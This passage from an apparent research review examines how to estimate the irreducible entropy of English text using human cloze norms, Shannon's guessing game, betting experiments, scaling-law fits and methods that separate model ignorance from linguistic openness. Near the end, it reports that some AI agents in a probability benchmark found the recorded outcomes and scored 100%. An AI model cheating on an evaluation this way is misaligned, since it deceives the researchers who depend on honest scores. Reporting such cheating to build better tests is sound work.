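Halving a surprisal means taking the square root of the probability. The toast probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32. These cannot be probabilities of competing next words, because they add up to 1.64, but their surprisals would predict reading times exactly as well as the original ones.

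The regression also uses only one probability from each context, that of the word in the text. If the passage continues with *butter*, the result is the same whether the model gave the rest of its probability to *jam* or to *gravel*. Errors on other words can show up only in contexts where those words occur. Reading time also depends on more than expectation. Shain and colleagues list word frequency, repetition, related words earlier in the text and the distance between grammatically linked words among the other influences. A model's surprisal might predict reading times partly because it correlates with these.

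A model whose surprisal predicts reading times better is not necessarily closer to the true distribution. The entropy of a text is the same for every model, so a model with lower average surprisal on text it has not memorized is closer to that distribution. GPT-3 has lower average surprisal than the smallest GPT-2, but the smallest GPT-2's surprisal predicts reading times better.

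## Why the spread of human answers is not the irreducible entropy of text

Average surprisal can be used to judge people's predictions as well as a model's. Treat the pooled answers to each context as a predictor h and score it on the words that actually came next, then score a language model q on the same words. Each average log loss equals the entropy of the text plus that predictor's average divergence from the true distribution p. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the entropy:

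loss(h) − loss(q) = average KL(p‖h) − average KL(p‖q)

The last term cannot be negative, so the human distribution diverges from the true one by at least loss(h) − loss(q). If the human answers have a loss of 5 bits per word and the model has a loss of 4, the human distribution is at least one bit per word away from p on average, however imperfect the model is. We can't tell from the losses alone whether people lack knowledge or have habits that affect which word they type.

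This argument holds only if the text is new to the model. If the model has memorized a passage, its loss can fall below the entropy. People and the model must also be given the same preceding text, because the next word may be less uncertain with more context.

The human answers also need fair smoothing, since the loss is infinite if nobody wrote the actual next word. Nair and Oh's formula smooths too heavily. Even if all 40 people wrote the correct word, it would give them a loss of 2.5 bits, so a model that gave the word a probability of only 0.5 would seem to predict better than they did. A fairer method mixes the share of people who gave each word with general word frequencies, in whatever proportion gives the lowest loss on separate passages. Researchers could also replace the model's probabilities with a smoothed sample of its answers, as Nair and Oh did, to check that its advantage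 does not come only from having exact probabilities.

Norms usually report the entropy of the answers, which is different from their loss. The two are equal on average if the answers are fully calibrated, meaning that whenever people's answers have a certain distribution, the words that follow have that distribution too. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, show what the entropy of a calibrated predictor consists of:

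average entropy of the predictions = entropy of the text + information in the context that the predictions leave unused

A predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated, but much of the spread in its predictions comes from ignoring the context. Calibrated human answers would likewise overstate the entropy of the text by the amount of information that people failed to use. Uncalibrated answers could overstate or understate it.

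### Do models predict text better than people?

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people and models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In their first experiment, 60 people worked through random passages, guessing the most likely next token and then seeing the right one. Across 18,530 guesses, the average participant was right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, were still right only 26% to 32% of the time.

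Part of the gap may arise because people are not used to guessing tokens. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because people found word fragments hard or because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

The second experiment is more relevant to the log-loss argument, which does not depend on accuracy, because it estimated people's perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits, so a perplexity of 16 is equivalent to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, and asking for the probability of the correct one would give the answer away, so the researchers asked for comparisons. Participants saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, the real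 one and one from the smallest GPT-2. They then estimated the probability that a given candidate was the real one, choosing from 11 options ranging from 1% to 99%.

Each answer implies a ratio between the person's probabilities for two tokens. If y is the real token, the ratios for all possible tokens x give its probability:

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)]

If someone's toast probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their ratios to *butter* are 1, 0.5 and 0.17. These add up to 1.67, and 1/1.67 gives back *butter*'s probability of 0.6. A full sum would take about 50,000 questions per context, so the researchers estimated it from roughly ten tokens drawn from GPT-2. They divided each ratio by GPT-2's probability for that token to correct for likely tokens being drawn more often.

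Participants could have exploited knowing that GPT-2 had produced one of the candidates. Someone who thought its choices were indistinguishable from real text would have answered 50% every time. To prevent this, the researchers weighted the reward by GPT-2's probability for the real token. The best answer is then h(x)/[h(x) + h(y)], whatever the participant believes about GPT-2.

The estimated human perplexity was higher than that of the smallest GPT-2. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study used only 120 contexts and assumed that everyone has the same expectations. Drawing so few comparison tokens makes the estimated human loss too low. Other features of the design make it too high, since some participants found the scoring hard to understand and nobody could express a ratio more extreme than 99 to 1. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be bad at stating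 calibrated probabilities, and conclude only that human perplexity is probably high.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) objects that the result may reflect how much general knowledge models can store. That matters when comparing how well people and models reason or plan. It is not a problem here, because if people lack facts that a better-informed predictor could use, their uncertainty would be larger than the irreducible entropy.

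A bigger difficulty is that norms pool answers from many people, which improves predictions. Suppose one person gives *butter* a probability of 0.9 and *jam* 0.1, and another gives them the reverse. If the next word is *butter*, their losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, or 1.74 on average. Their pooled distribution gives *butter* 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. Pooled answers can therefore do better than a typical participant, and the two experiments do not show how much better.

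The evidence on pooled answers is mixed. Shlegeris and colleagues cite work by Goldstein and colleagues in which the pooled answers of 50 people correctly predicted 28% of the words in a podcast transcript, while GPT-2 predicted 36%. Botch and Finn found that pooled answers were more accurate than models for selected words in a spoken story, but the models were given only the previous 100 words. Both studies compared accuracy. Scoring pooled answers and a current model by log loss, on passages written after the model's training, would settle the matter for the norms, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

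### What people do not know and what they forget

In some contexts, however, people's answers clearly reflect missing knowledge. In one Provo passage, the next word is *Carrington*, the name of an astronomer. Oh and Linzen compared the 41 participants' answers with Llama 3's predictions. The model gave high probabilities to astronomers' names, including *Carrington*, which was not among the participants' five most common answers. Their answers varied because they didn't know the name, not because a writer describing this event could have named any of several astronomers.

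Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ___". An accurate text continues with *Tupelo*, so the entropy of the next word is close to 0. The table uses three imaginary groups of 100 people to quantify the problem.

| Answers | Entropy of the answers (bits) | Log loss on *Tupelo* (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 write *Tupelo* | 0 | 0 |
| 20 write *Tupelo*, and 10 write each of eight other cities | 3.12 | 2.32 |
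| 10 write *Tupelo*, and 90 write *Memphis* | 0.47 | 3.32 |

Ignorance produces a wide spread of answers in the second group and a narrow one in the third, where most people make the same mistake. The third group looks much more certain, but its answers predict the next word less well. A model that matched either group perfectly would be calibrated to human uncertainty but would still get the fact about Elvis wrong.

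The difference in knowledge is unsurprising given how much more text models are trained on. Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's training data contained as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Oh and Linzen also suggest that models have learned far more idioms and set phrases, from many more dialects, than any one reader.

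They say the evidence that this explains differences in reading is preliminary. Proper names are much more predictable to models than to readers, and the mismatch is greater for larger models, but these are correlations in ordinary reading data. Oh and Linzen propose a more direct test, in which researchers time people as they read factual sentences and then ask them whether they knew the facts.

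People also lose information that was in the text itself. Vaidya and colleagues studied this with passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, each shown two to four times in a row. They showed 100 people the words one at a time, for 400 milliseconds each. About every 13 words, the display paused, and participants saw the previous ten words and guessed the next one. They knew that text would repeat, but not where.

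Once a passage starts to repeat, a predictor that remembers it can predict almost every word, so little of the uncertainty is irreducible. GPT-2 was nearly perfect after a single presentation, while people improved only modestly with each one. For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy across words fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. Some of that fall is expected, because the accuracy of a model that is almost always right varies little from word to word. The difference in accuracy is clearer evidence that people had forgotten much of what they read.

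Forgetting probably matters less in the Provo norms, because the passages are short and participants saw all the preceding words each time they answered. It should matter more in studies of spoken stories and of long texts, such as a novel in which a character reappears after many chapters. There, people would answer from what they remember of the context, while the model could use all of it.

### Test passages in training data

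In the Carrington example, Llama 3 may have learned about the astronomer from other texts, or it may have seen the Provo passage itself. A fact learned elsewhere counts as knowledge because it would also help the model predict new texts about him. If the model instead memorized the passage, its low loss there is no evidence about the entropy of English, since the memorization helps only with that passage.

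In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler measured how much of five sets of reading materials appears in two collections of training text. The first was the part of the Pile used to train the Pythia models, about 300 billion tokens. The second was OpenWebText, which has about 8.7 billion tokens and resembles GPT-2's undisclosed training data. For each passage, they looked for the longest sequence of tokens that also occurs in the training text.

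Provo was the only set with passages that appeared in full in both collections. Most of the Provo passages with large overlaps occurred fewer than ten times in each collection. The researchers therefore describe the leakage as mostly harmless. It was harmless for their question about reading times, because larger models still did worse when they trained three new models on about 21 billion tokens of text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage.

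The log-loss argument needs a stricter standard because it compares the size of two losses, and even a few memorized passages could make a model look better than the pooled human answers. Oh and Linzen note that models can sometimes memorize a text after a handful of exposures. When Oh, Zhu and Schuler trained their models on the test passages for a few steps, the loss fell most for the largest model. Their search required exact matches, so it would miss a slightly altered passage. Developers have trained later models on much larger collections, and the Provo passages have been public since 2018, so a current model's loss on them is weak evidence about the entropy of text.

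The obvious remedy for memorization is to use text written after the model's training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this with web pages collected in August 2026 and found that new text is not necessarily harder to predict. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, had a loss of 0.57 bits per byte on the 2026 text and 0.69 on web text from 2019, which it could have seen in training. The two samples differ in content, and some of the newer pages may have been written by language models, so a difference in loss between them does not show how much the model has memorized. Comparing people with models therefore requires both to predict the same new passages.

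### Guessing and betting on letters

Researchers tried to measure the entropy of English long before they had good language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess each next character of a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson until they got it right. There were 27 possible characters, the 26 letters and the space. With 100 characters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

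Shannon calculated two limits from the share of characters that took one guess (q₁), two guesses (q₂) and so on:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy per character ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Suppose that 80% of characters take one guess and 20% take two. The right-hand side is then 0.72 bits. It is an upper limit because an identical guesser could reconstruct every letter of the text from the sequence of guess numbers. The left-hand side is 0.4 bits, which is the entropy of the least uncertain arrangement that could produce these percentages. In that arrangement, 60% of characters are certain and the other 40% are an even choice between two.

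Shannon's limits for the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character with 100 characters of context. The upper limit holds for any guesser, but Shannon proved the lower one only for an ideal predictor, who always guesses letters in order of their true probability. Someone who doesn't know the right name needs more guesses, which can push the lower limit above the real entropy. Shannon thought other slack in the formula more than made up for this, but he based that on rough calculations. His lower limit therefore depends on the same assumption about human knowledge as the norms do.

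Cover and King (1978) asked people to bet on the next character instead. Participants divided their capital among the 27 symbols, and the money on the right one was multiplied by 27. Someone who always puts half their capital on the right symbol therefore multiplies it by 13.5 each time. The entropy estimate is log₂ 27 minus the average log₂ of this multiplier, which in this example is log₂ 27 − log₂ 13.5 = 1 bit. This is the person's average log loss, so betting measures the quantity in the bound directly and collects a whole distribution from each person.

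*Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that the estimates for Cover and King's 12 participants ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character on the same Jefferson biography. Combining all 12 people's bets gave 1.25, lower than the best individual's estimate. The wide range shows that much of a typical person's uncertainty did not come from the text itself, since other participants were less uncertain when given the same words.

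Ren and colleagues first tried an online betting method, but most participants gave up before finishing, so they used Shannon's guessing game. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper limit they measured was 1.41 bits per character, at the 70th character of a sentence. They fitted a curve to estimate the value for unlimited context and got 1.22. This estimate depends on the formula for the curve, which does not come from any theory of language. The researchers also could not check participants' English proficiency or stop them from searching for the sentences online.

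### The constant in scaling laws

Scaling laws estimate the floor from models alone. A typical formula for how loss L depends on the number of parameters N is

L(N) = E + A/N^α

where researchers choose E, A and α to fit the losses of models of different sizes. Like Arora and Goyal, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) interprets E, the loss that ever larger models would approach, as the entropy of the next token given its context. The identity behind this is exact, but it applies to the true entropy. The fitted constant is an extrapolation from a particular set of models.

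Small errors in the measured losses can cause much larger errors in E. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25. The second improvement is half the first, so the formula gives an E of 2.00. Changing the last loss to 2.27 would raise E to 2.07, and changing it to 2.23 would lower E to 1.91. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a related problem with six Pythia models, where leaving out the constant changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two. The paper adds that one often can't get a sufficiently accurate value of the constant until one has found the best formula for the loss.

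Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the irreducible entropy of text remains uncertain even when estimated from many models. For the text from August 2026, their central estimate was 0.317 nats per byte, and the fits allowed anything from 0.260 to 0.352. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved a loss of 0.334, and the entropy cannot be higher than a loss achieved on new text, so they cut the range off at 0.334. The fits had not ruled out the higher values, which were excluded only by a measurement from a better model. The researchers call the uncertainty about the entropy the most important limitation of their results.

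The older web text gave a similar result. An earlier extrapolation had put the floor at 0.437 nats per byte, but GLM-4.5-Base had a loss of 0.417 on the same passages. Either the estimated floor was too high or the model had memorized some of the text, which dates from 2019. It is not possible to tell which from these numbers alone.

Text may not have a single irreducible entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how loss fell with longer contexts on children's-style stories and Wikipedia articles. Different types of model approached the same curve as the training data grew, which suggests that the decline is a property of the text. Scheibner and colleagues raise the possibility, which goes back to Hilberg's reanalysis of Shannon's data, that the entropy per character of web text keeps falling toward zero as the context grows, but in their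 data the entropy of poems seemed to level off. A constant fitted to models with a fixed context length would then apply only to that length and that kind of text.

The published estimates use different units as well. One nat is 1.44 bits, and an English token averages four to five characters. Plain English letters take one byte each. The constant in the original Chinchilla formula is 1.69 nats per token, although Arora and Goyal give it as 1.61.

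| Estimate | Text | Context | Published value | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, 1951 | Jefferson biography, 27 symbols | 100 characters | 0.6–1.3 bits per character | 0.6–1.3 per character |
| Betting, 1978 | Jefferson biography, 27 symbols | earlier text of the book | 1.25 bits per character, 12 people combined | 1.25 per character |
| Guessing online, 2019 | *Wall Street Journal*, 27 symbols | unlimited, by extrapolation | 1.22 bits per character | 1.22 per character |
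| Chinchilla constant, 2022 | the models' training text | fixed by the models | 1.69 nats per token | 2.4 per token, or about 0.5 per character |
| Best measured loss, 2026 | web text from August 2026, all characters | up to about 1,000 tokens | 0.334 nats per byte | 0.48 per byte |
| Scaling-law floor, 2026 | web text from August 2026, all characters | up to about 1,000 tokens | 0.317 (0.260–0.334) nats per byte | 0.46 (0.38–0.48) per byte |

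The model figures are less than half the human estimates from betting and online guessing, but we can't treat the difference as a measure of human ignorance. The human experiments removed capitals and punctuation, which the models had to predict. Web pages also contain menus and standard phrases that are easier to predict than a biography, and the models usually had much more context. Some of the figures are upper limits, and others are extrapolations to untested conditions.

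These averages also can't be compared directly with the entropy of cloze answers. With Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word plus a space, one bit per character is about 5.5 bits per word. Answers to the sentence about bees in Peelle and colleagues' norms have an entropy of 2.66 bits, but the researchers wrote the sentence for an experiment and asked only about its last word. A corpus average covers every word of ordinary text, so it can't show whether 2.66 bits is too high or too low for that sentence.

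## Using the norms to tell model ignorance from linguistic openness

A model's own probabilities can't show how open a particular sentence is either. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that any set of probabilities over K possible answers is compatible with both perfect knowledge and serious ignorance. The KL divergence is zero if the true proportions equal the model's probabilities, but it is at least log K if the only right answer is the one the model gives the lowest probability, since that probability is at most 1/K. For example, a model that gives *butter* 0.4, *jam* 0.4 and *honey* 0.2 may match the true proportions exactly. But if everyone writes *honey*, the divergence is 2.32 bits, and no calculation on those three numbers can distinguish the two cases.

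Word-prediction norms add an estimate of the truth that does not come from the model. The estimate is flawed, but it supports some conclusions about single contexts.

### Comparing two entropies and a distance

For each context, a researcher estimates the human entropy, corrected for sample size, and the model's entropy over words that participants could have given. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues classed sentences below 1 bit as low-entropy and those above 2.5 bits as high-entropy. The same limits would work here, leaving contexts in between undecided. The total variation distance (TVD) then shows whether people and the model put their probability on the same words. It counts as large only if it is clearly above what sampling noise alone would produce for a perfect model.

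| People | Model | If the distance is small | If the distance is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree | concentrated | The model gives people's usual answer, which may be wrong | People and the model favor different words, so at least one side is wrong about what usually comes next |
| agree | spread out | The model's extra entropy comes from many very improbable words | The fault probably lies in the model or in how researchers obtained its answers |
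| differ | concentrated | Unusual: people have one clear favorite and many one-off answers | The model knows more than people do, or it is overconfident |
| differ | spread out | The context is open, or people and the model lack the same knowledge | The model expects different words from people |

The distance matters even when the entropies differ a lot. Suppose everyone ends a sentence with *stamp*, and a model gives *stamp* 0.85 and divides the other 0.15 evenly among 50,000 tokens. Its entropy is 2.95 bits, which suggests serious uncertainty, but its error is small (a TVD of only 0.15) because most of its probability is on *stamp*.

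The strongest evidence of model ignorance comes from contexts where people agree on the next word but the model's main probabilities are spread over several words. Tomov and colleagues explain that if only one answer is right, the divergence equals the surprisal of that answer. A model that gives no word more than 0.23 is then at least 2.1 bits from the truth, whichever word is right. Concentrated probabilities are weaker evidence that the model is right, because they may favor the wrong word. Tomov and colleagues show that this must be uncommon if the model is often confident and has a low average loss, but it can still happen in any one sentence.

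### *Sin* and *exclusive*

Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues picked out the two English sentences for which GPT-4o's entropy was furthest above and furthest below the human value. The model's figures come from 100 samples with the strict prompt.

| Sentence | Most common human answer | Most common GPT-4o answer | Human entropy (bits) | GPT-4o entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother was against swearing, calling it a ___ | *sin*, 86% | a word with 23% | 1.03 | 4.07 |
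| The elite country club was luxurious and ___ | *expensive*, 26% | *exclusive*, 96% | 4.29 | 0.30 |

The paper does not report TVDs, but these figures set lower limits on them, because TVD is at least as large as the difference in probability on any single word. GPT-4o gave *sin* at most 23% of the time, so the TVD for the first sentence is at least 0.63. At most 26% of people can have written *exclusive*, so the TVD for the second is at least 0.70, and both distances are too large to be explained by sampling error.

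GPT-4o's varied answers to the sentence about swearing may not show a model fault, although they seem to. The model has very likely learned that people call swearing a sin, and the test would have spread its answers anyway. The researchers told it to "be diverse and creative". They also asked it for the next word of a fragment, while the participants had to finish the sentence. The model could sensibly answer *bad*, as in "calling it a bad habit", but that word would have left a participant's sentence unfinished.

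The third feature is the temperature of 1.5. Imagine a model that gives *sin* its human share of 86.4% and divides the rest among 136 words at 0.1% each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would cut *sin* to 40%. This accounts for much of the gap, and the instructions could plausibly account for the rest. A better test would be to use a base model at a temperature of 1 and compute the probability of *sin* followed by a period, as a share of the total probability of all single words followed by a period. If that share were also about 0.2, the error would be in the model's distribution.

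Temperature can't explain why GPT-4o's answers to the country club sentence varied so little, because a high temperature makes answers more varied. If GPT-4o produced *exclusive* 96% of the time at a temperature of 1.5, it would have produced it more than 99% of the time at 1. The wording of the prompt may still be responsible, since GPT-4o's average entropy changed by more than 1.5 bits when the researchers switched prompts. Or the model's answers may reflect written English. People gave *role* after "He played a key" much less often than web text does, and "luxurious and exclusive" could be a similar set phrase. Searching a large corpus would help settle whether it is.

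Chat models also have trouble varying their answers when they should. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat gave "heads" a probability of almost 1 when asked to flip a coin, although they could reason correctly about the chances when asked. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes the same mismatch for a biased coin. A model told that heads has a probability of 0.7 repeats that figure, but its token probabilities do not match it. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among five directions and actions in a game favored *up*, but they favored *left* and *right* when the options were reordered.

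A low entropy from a chat model may therefore mean only that it repeats itself. Researchers could check this by asking the model what percentage of people would give each word. If GPT-4o put *expensive* near 26% and still answered *exclusive* every time, it would be able to estimate the human distribution well but not sample from it. Researchers would need to request each sample separately, because a model that gives many samples in a single response has access to its earlier answers. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) attributes the better results of single-response sampling to this access.

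### When people disagree

The human entropy of 4.29 bits for the country club sentence does not show why people's answers vary. Many adjectives might fit, most participants might not know the right word, or each participant might have a lasting preference. The first explanation is the most plausible here because there is no fact to know, but that judgment comes from reading the sentence, not from the entropy. Answers for the Provo passage about Carrington vary about as widely, and there a reader would conclude that most participants didn't know the right word.

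A close match between people and a model doesn't settle the question either, since both may lack the same fact. People can also be wrong where the model is right. If most participants give *Memphis* as Elvis Presley's birthplace and the model confidently gives *Tupelo*, the sentence falls in the table's category for confident disagreement, but the mistake is the participants'. Agreement among people is good evidence of a model fault only where they are unlikely to share a mistake.

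### Using a larger model instead of people

Ahdritz and colleagues used a large model instead of human answers to estimate what a smaller model could have predicted. They took Wikipedia articles created after the models' training and found tokens where the small model had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They counted its uncertainty as ignorance if the large model's entropy for the same token was below about 0.2 bits, and as linguistic openness if the large model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits.

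They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict these labels from the small model's internal activations. The probe's score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random token of one kind above a random token of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. With LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.94, while the small model's entropy alone scored 0.54. Although trained only on Wikipedia, the probe still scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on a question-and-answer site. A probe for a Pythia model fell from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code.

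The task was easier than real use would be, because the researchers left out tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain. When they put these back and set the threshold at 1 bit, accuracy for the pair of models with 7 and 65 billion parameters fell from the high 80s to about 75%. They had also used equal numbers of the two kinds of token, which are not equally common in ordinary text.

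Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge a bigger problem with the labels, which is that anything the large model doesn't know counts as openness. A confident mistake by the large model would also count as knowledge. Word-prediction norms could expose some of these errors, since a token that nearly every participant predicts should not be labeled "open". Norms can't replace the large model, though, because they can't cover the millions of tokens of running text that it can label.

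### Showing the model a possible answer

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no second model. They append one of the small model's likely next tokens to the context, insert a marker for the start of a new document, and then repeat the original context. The model now predicts the next token after seeing one possible answer. They expected the model to copy that answer if it lacked the relevant fact, and to keep its probabilities spread out if the context was open. They repeat the procedure for several candidate tokens and use the lowest resulting entropy.

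A small model was trained on artificial questions, each with one bit showing whether its answer was fixed or random. As expected, the model copied the supplied answer only when the question had a fixed answer. The results on real text were modest. The AUC was 0.71 for the LLaMA pair with 7 and 30 billion parameters and 0.61 for the pair with 30 and 65 billion, compared with about 0.55 from entropy alone. Without the marker between the two copies, the AUC was 0.56. For Pythia models, the AUC was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy alone.

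In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a related test for questions, called iterative prompting. Tomov and colleagues describe it as measuring how well a model's answer holds up when the prompt contains misleading information. They object that the test relies on unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to such information. A model might repeat a suggested answer because it tends to copy from the prompt, regardless of what it learned in training.

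Johnson and colleagues make copying informative by training for it. Their model learns from pairs of independent answers to the same input and may look at the first while predicting the second. If it already knows the true proportions, the first answer tells it nothing new. For an answer y, their measure of ignorance is

q(y) × [q(y | y already given) − q(y)]

If the model treats a coin as certain to be fair, both probabilities are 0.5 and the measure is 0. Now suppose the coin gives heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the model treats the two cases as equally likely. Its first prediction for heads is again 0.5. After one head, the prediction should rise to 0.82, because the coin probably favors heads. The measure is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which is the variance of the true probability around 0.5. This result is reliable if the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated.

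The norms contain suitable data, since 40 answers to a Provo context make 780 pairs. But a model trained on these pairs would learn to estimate how well it predicts participants' answers. It would learn to reproduce the distribution of their guesses about Elvis, so this method can't detect knowledge that the participants lack.

### Questions with several right answers

Most other methods were developed for questions, and semantic entropy is among the best known. As *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a program samples several answers, uses a second model to group those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. This method would count *sofa* and *couch* as one answer but *butter* and *jam* as two, so it treats an open sentence the same way as a missing fact.

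Semantic entropy also fails when every sampled answer has the same wrong meaning, because the entropy is then zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers are wrong when all the samples agree in meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.58, while probes on the model's activations reached 0.77 to 0.92.

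Questions with several right answers can cause the opposite error. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes an experiment with 539 questions, each in three versions. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any one of several, and the third leaves out so much that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. GPT-5 rewrote the questions and people checked every one. The researchers then tested how well 16 methods picked out five models' wrong answers, scoring a perfect ranking 1 and a random one 0.

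All 16 methods did worse, on average, when questions had several right answers. The score for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and the score for asking models to state their confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. Correct answers looked uncertain because the models divided their probability among them. When questions were unclear, models usually chose one interpretation and kept to it, so they looked more certain than when they answered clear questions wrongly. A smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same decline, so the problem is not confined to older models.

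Clarifying the question separates the two uncertainties only for the third version. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* describes methods that generate several clarifications of an input. They count differences between the clarifications as ambiguity, and any spread that remains within one as ignorance. The toast sentence is already clear, so such a method would wrongly attribute the choice between *butter* and *jam* to the model's ignorance.

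Tomov and colleagues estimated the right proportions for questions with several answers by counting how often each answer appears with the question's key words in English Wikipedia. The questions came from two existing collections, AmbigQA and *MAQA* (2024). For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the target is 0.67 and 0.33. They then computed each model's divergence from the target and checked whether a method ranks questions with a larger divergence above those with a smaller one. A score of 0.5 again means guessing. The ranges below cover six models, three of them base models.

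| Method | TriviaQA, one right answer | 468 questions from *MAQA* | 2,553 questions from AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Among the most open questions, many of the methods tended to rank the questions backwards, because a model was usually closer to the target when its answers were widely spread than when it seemed confident. Disagreement among models fails as a measure of ignorance for a similar reason. If three models each assign all their probability to different answers, they disagree as much as possible, but their average may match the true proportions exactly.

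The probes did much worse here than in the work of Ahdritz and colleagues. But here they had to estimate how far a model is from the right proportions when a context has several continuations, which is harder than recognizing that a context has only one.

Wikipedia counts are a doubtful standard for those proportions. Elsa may appear more often because articles discuss her more, which doesn't show how often people would name her. Tomov and colleagues found similar proportions in two other collections of text, which suggests that the counts are stable but not that they are the right target. A chat model that always answers "Elsa" may also have learned that Anna is a princess. This objection applies less to the base models, but the methods did poorly on those too. Norms have the advantage of recording people's answers to the same context that the model is given.

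### Sources with known probabilities

Researchers know the true distribution exactly only when they have built the source. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) used one language model to define an artificial language and trained others on text sampled from it. The first model supplied the exact probability of every sequence, so any difference between its probabilities and those of the trained models was an error in the trained models. They gave too little probability to sequences from the language, especially rare ones, and too much to rare ill-formed sequences. This matters for the norms because human answers provide almost no information about rare words. The models tested were small by current standards.

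*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to current models. It simulates peer review, loan defaults and attempts by an AI system to leak information. In each simulation, hidden facts fully determine the outcome, and a short memo reveals only some of them. The researchers can therefore calculate the exact chance of each outcome given the memo, such as an 86% chance that a simulated paper is accepted. They control the amount of irreducible uncertainty by hiding more or fewer facts.

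For each test case, 16 models received 25 example memos with their outcomes, and KL divergence measured how far the models' stated probabilities were from the exact ones. GPT-5.6 Terra was closest on peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 was closest on the other two. No group of human participants could supply exact probabilities for such a comparison. Dai and colleagues point out that the sampling error in repeated human judgments can hide small differences between good models.

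Exact probabilities also help researchers detect cheating. Some AI agents in the study found the recorded outcomes and scored 100% on them, but did worse than the best possible predictor when the researchers scored the same predictions against the true chances. A language model that has memorized the Provo passages has a similar advantage on the words that actually came next, but researchers can't calculate the true chances for those words.

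These tasks have exact probabilities, but they have little to do with ordinary sentences. The memos have two possible outcomes, and a model must learn their probabilities from examples. A model could estimate loan defaults well and still assign poor probabilities to the words that might follow "She spread her toast with". Artificial sources are better suited to testing methods for separating ignorance from openness, because there is little reason to trust a method on English if it fails when the answer is known.

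### What better norms would include

Researchers collected most existing norms to choose sentences for experiments, so they had no reason to record what participants knew. The knowledge check that Oh and Linzen propose for reading experiments would also work for a cloze task. Participants should take it after answering, so that it does not give the answers away. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 people wrote *Tupelo*, and the entropy of all the answers was 3.12 bits. If only those 20 pass the check, the entropy among people who know the fact is zero, so the whole spread came from ignorance. The check would not help with the toast sentence, which contains no fact to ask about.

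A short questionnaire cannot cover all the knowledge that technical passages draw on, so researchers could give these passages to experts as well as to a general group. If astronomers agree on a word where students do not, the students' answers varied because of ignorance. If the astronomers' answers vary just as much, linguistic openness is a better explanation, though the astronomers may all lack the same piece of information. The groups need to be the same size, because raw entropy rises with the number of answers. Oh and Linzen cite evidence that models can capture effects of expertise on reading. Some training on biology and physics textbooks helped models predict how specialists read, but too much made the predictions worse.

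To separate indecision from lasting differences between people, researchers need to ask each participant again after several weeks, as in the German repeat-testing study, and compare how often people repeat their own answers with how often they match other people's. Fifty people answering twice would produce as many answers as 100 people answering once. With 50 people, the repeat rate for a single sentence would have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so the comparison would be more useful for groups of similar sentences.

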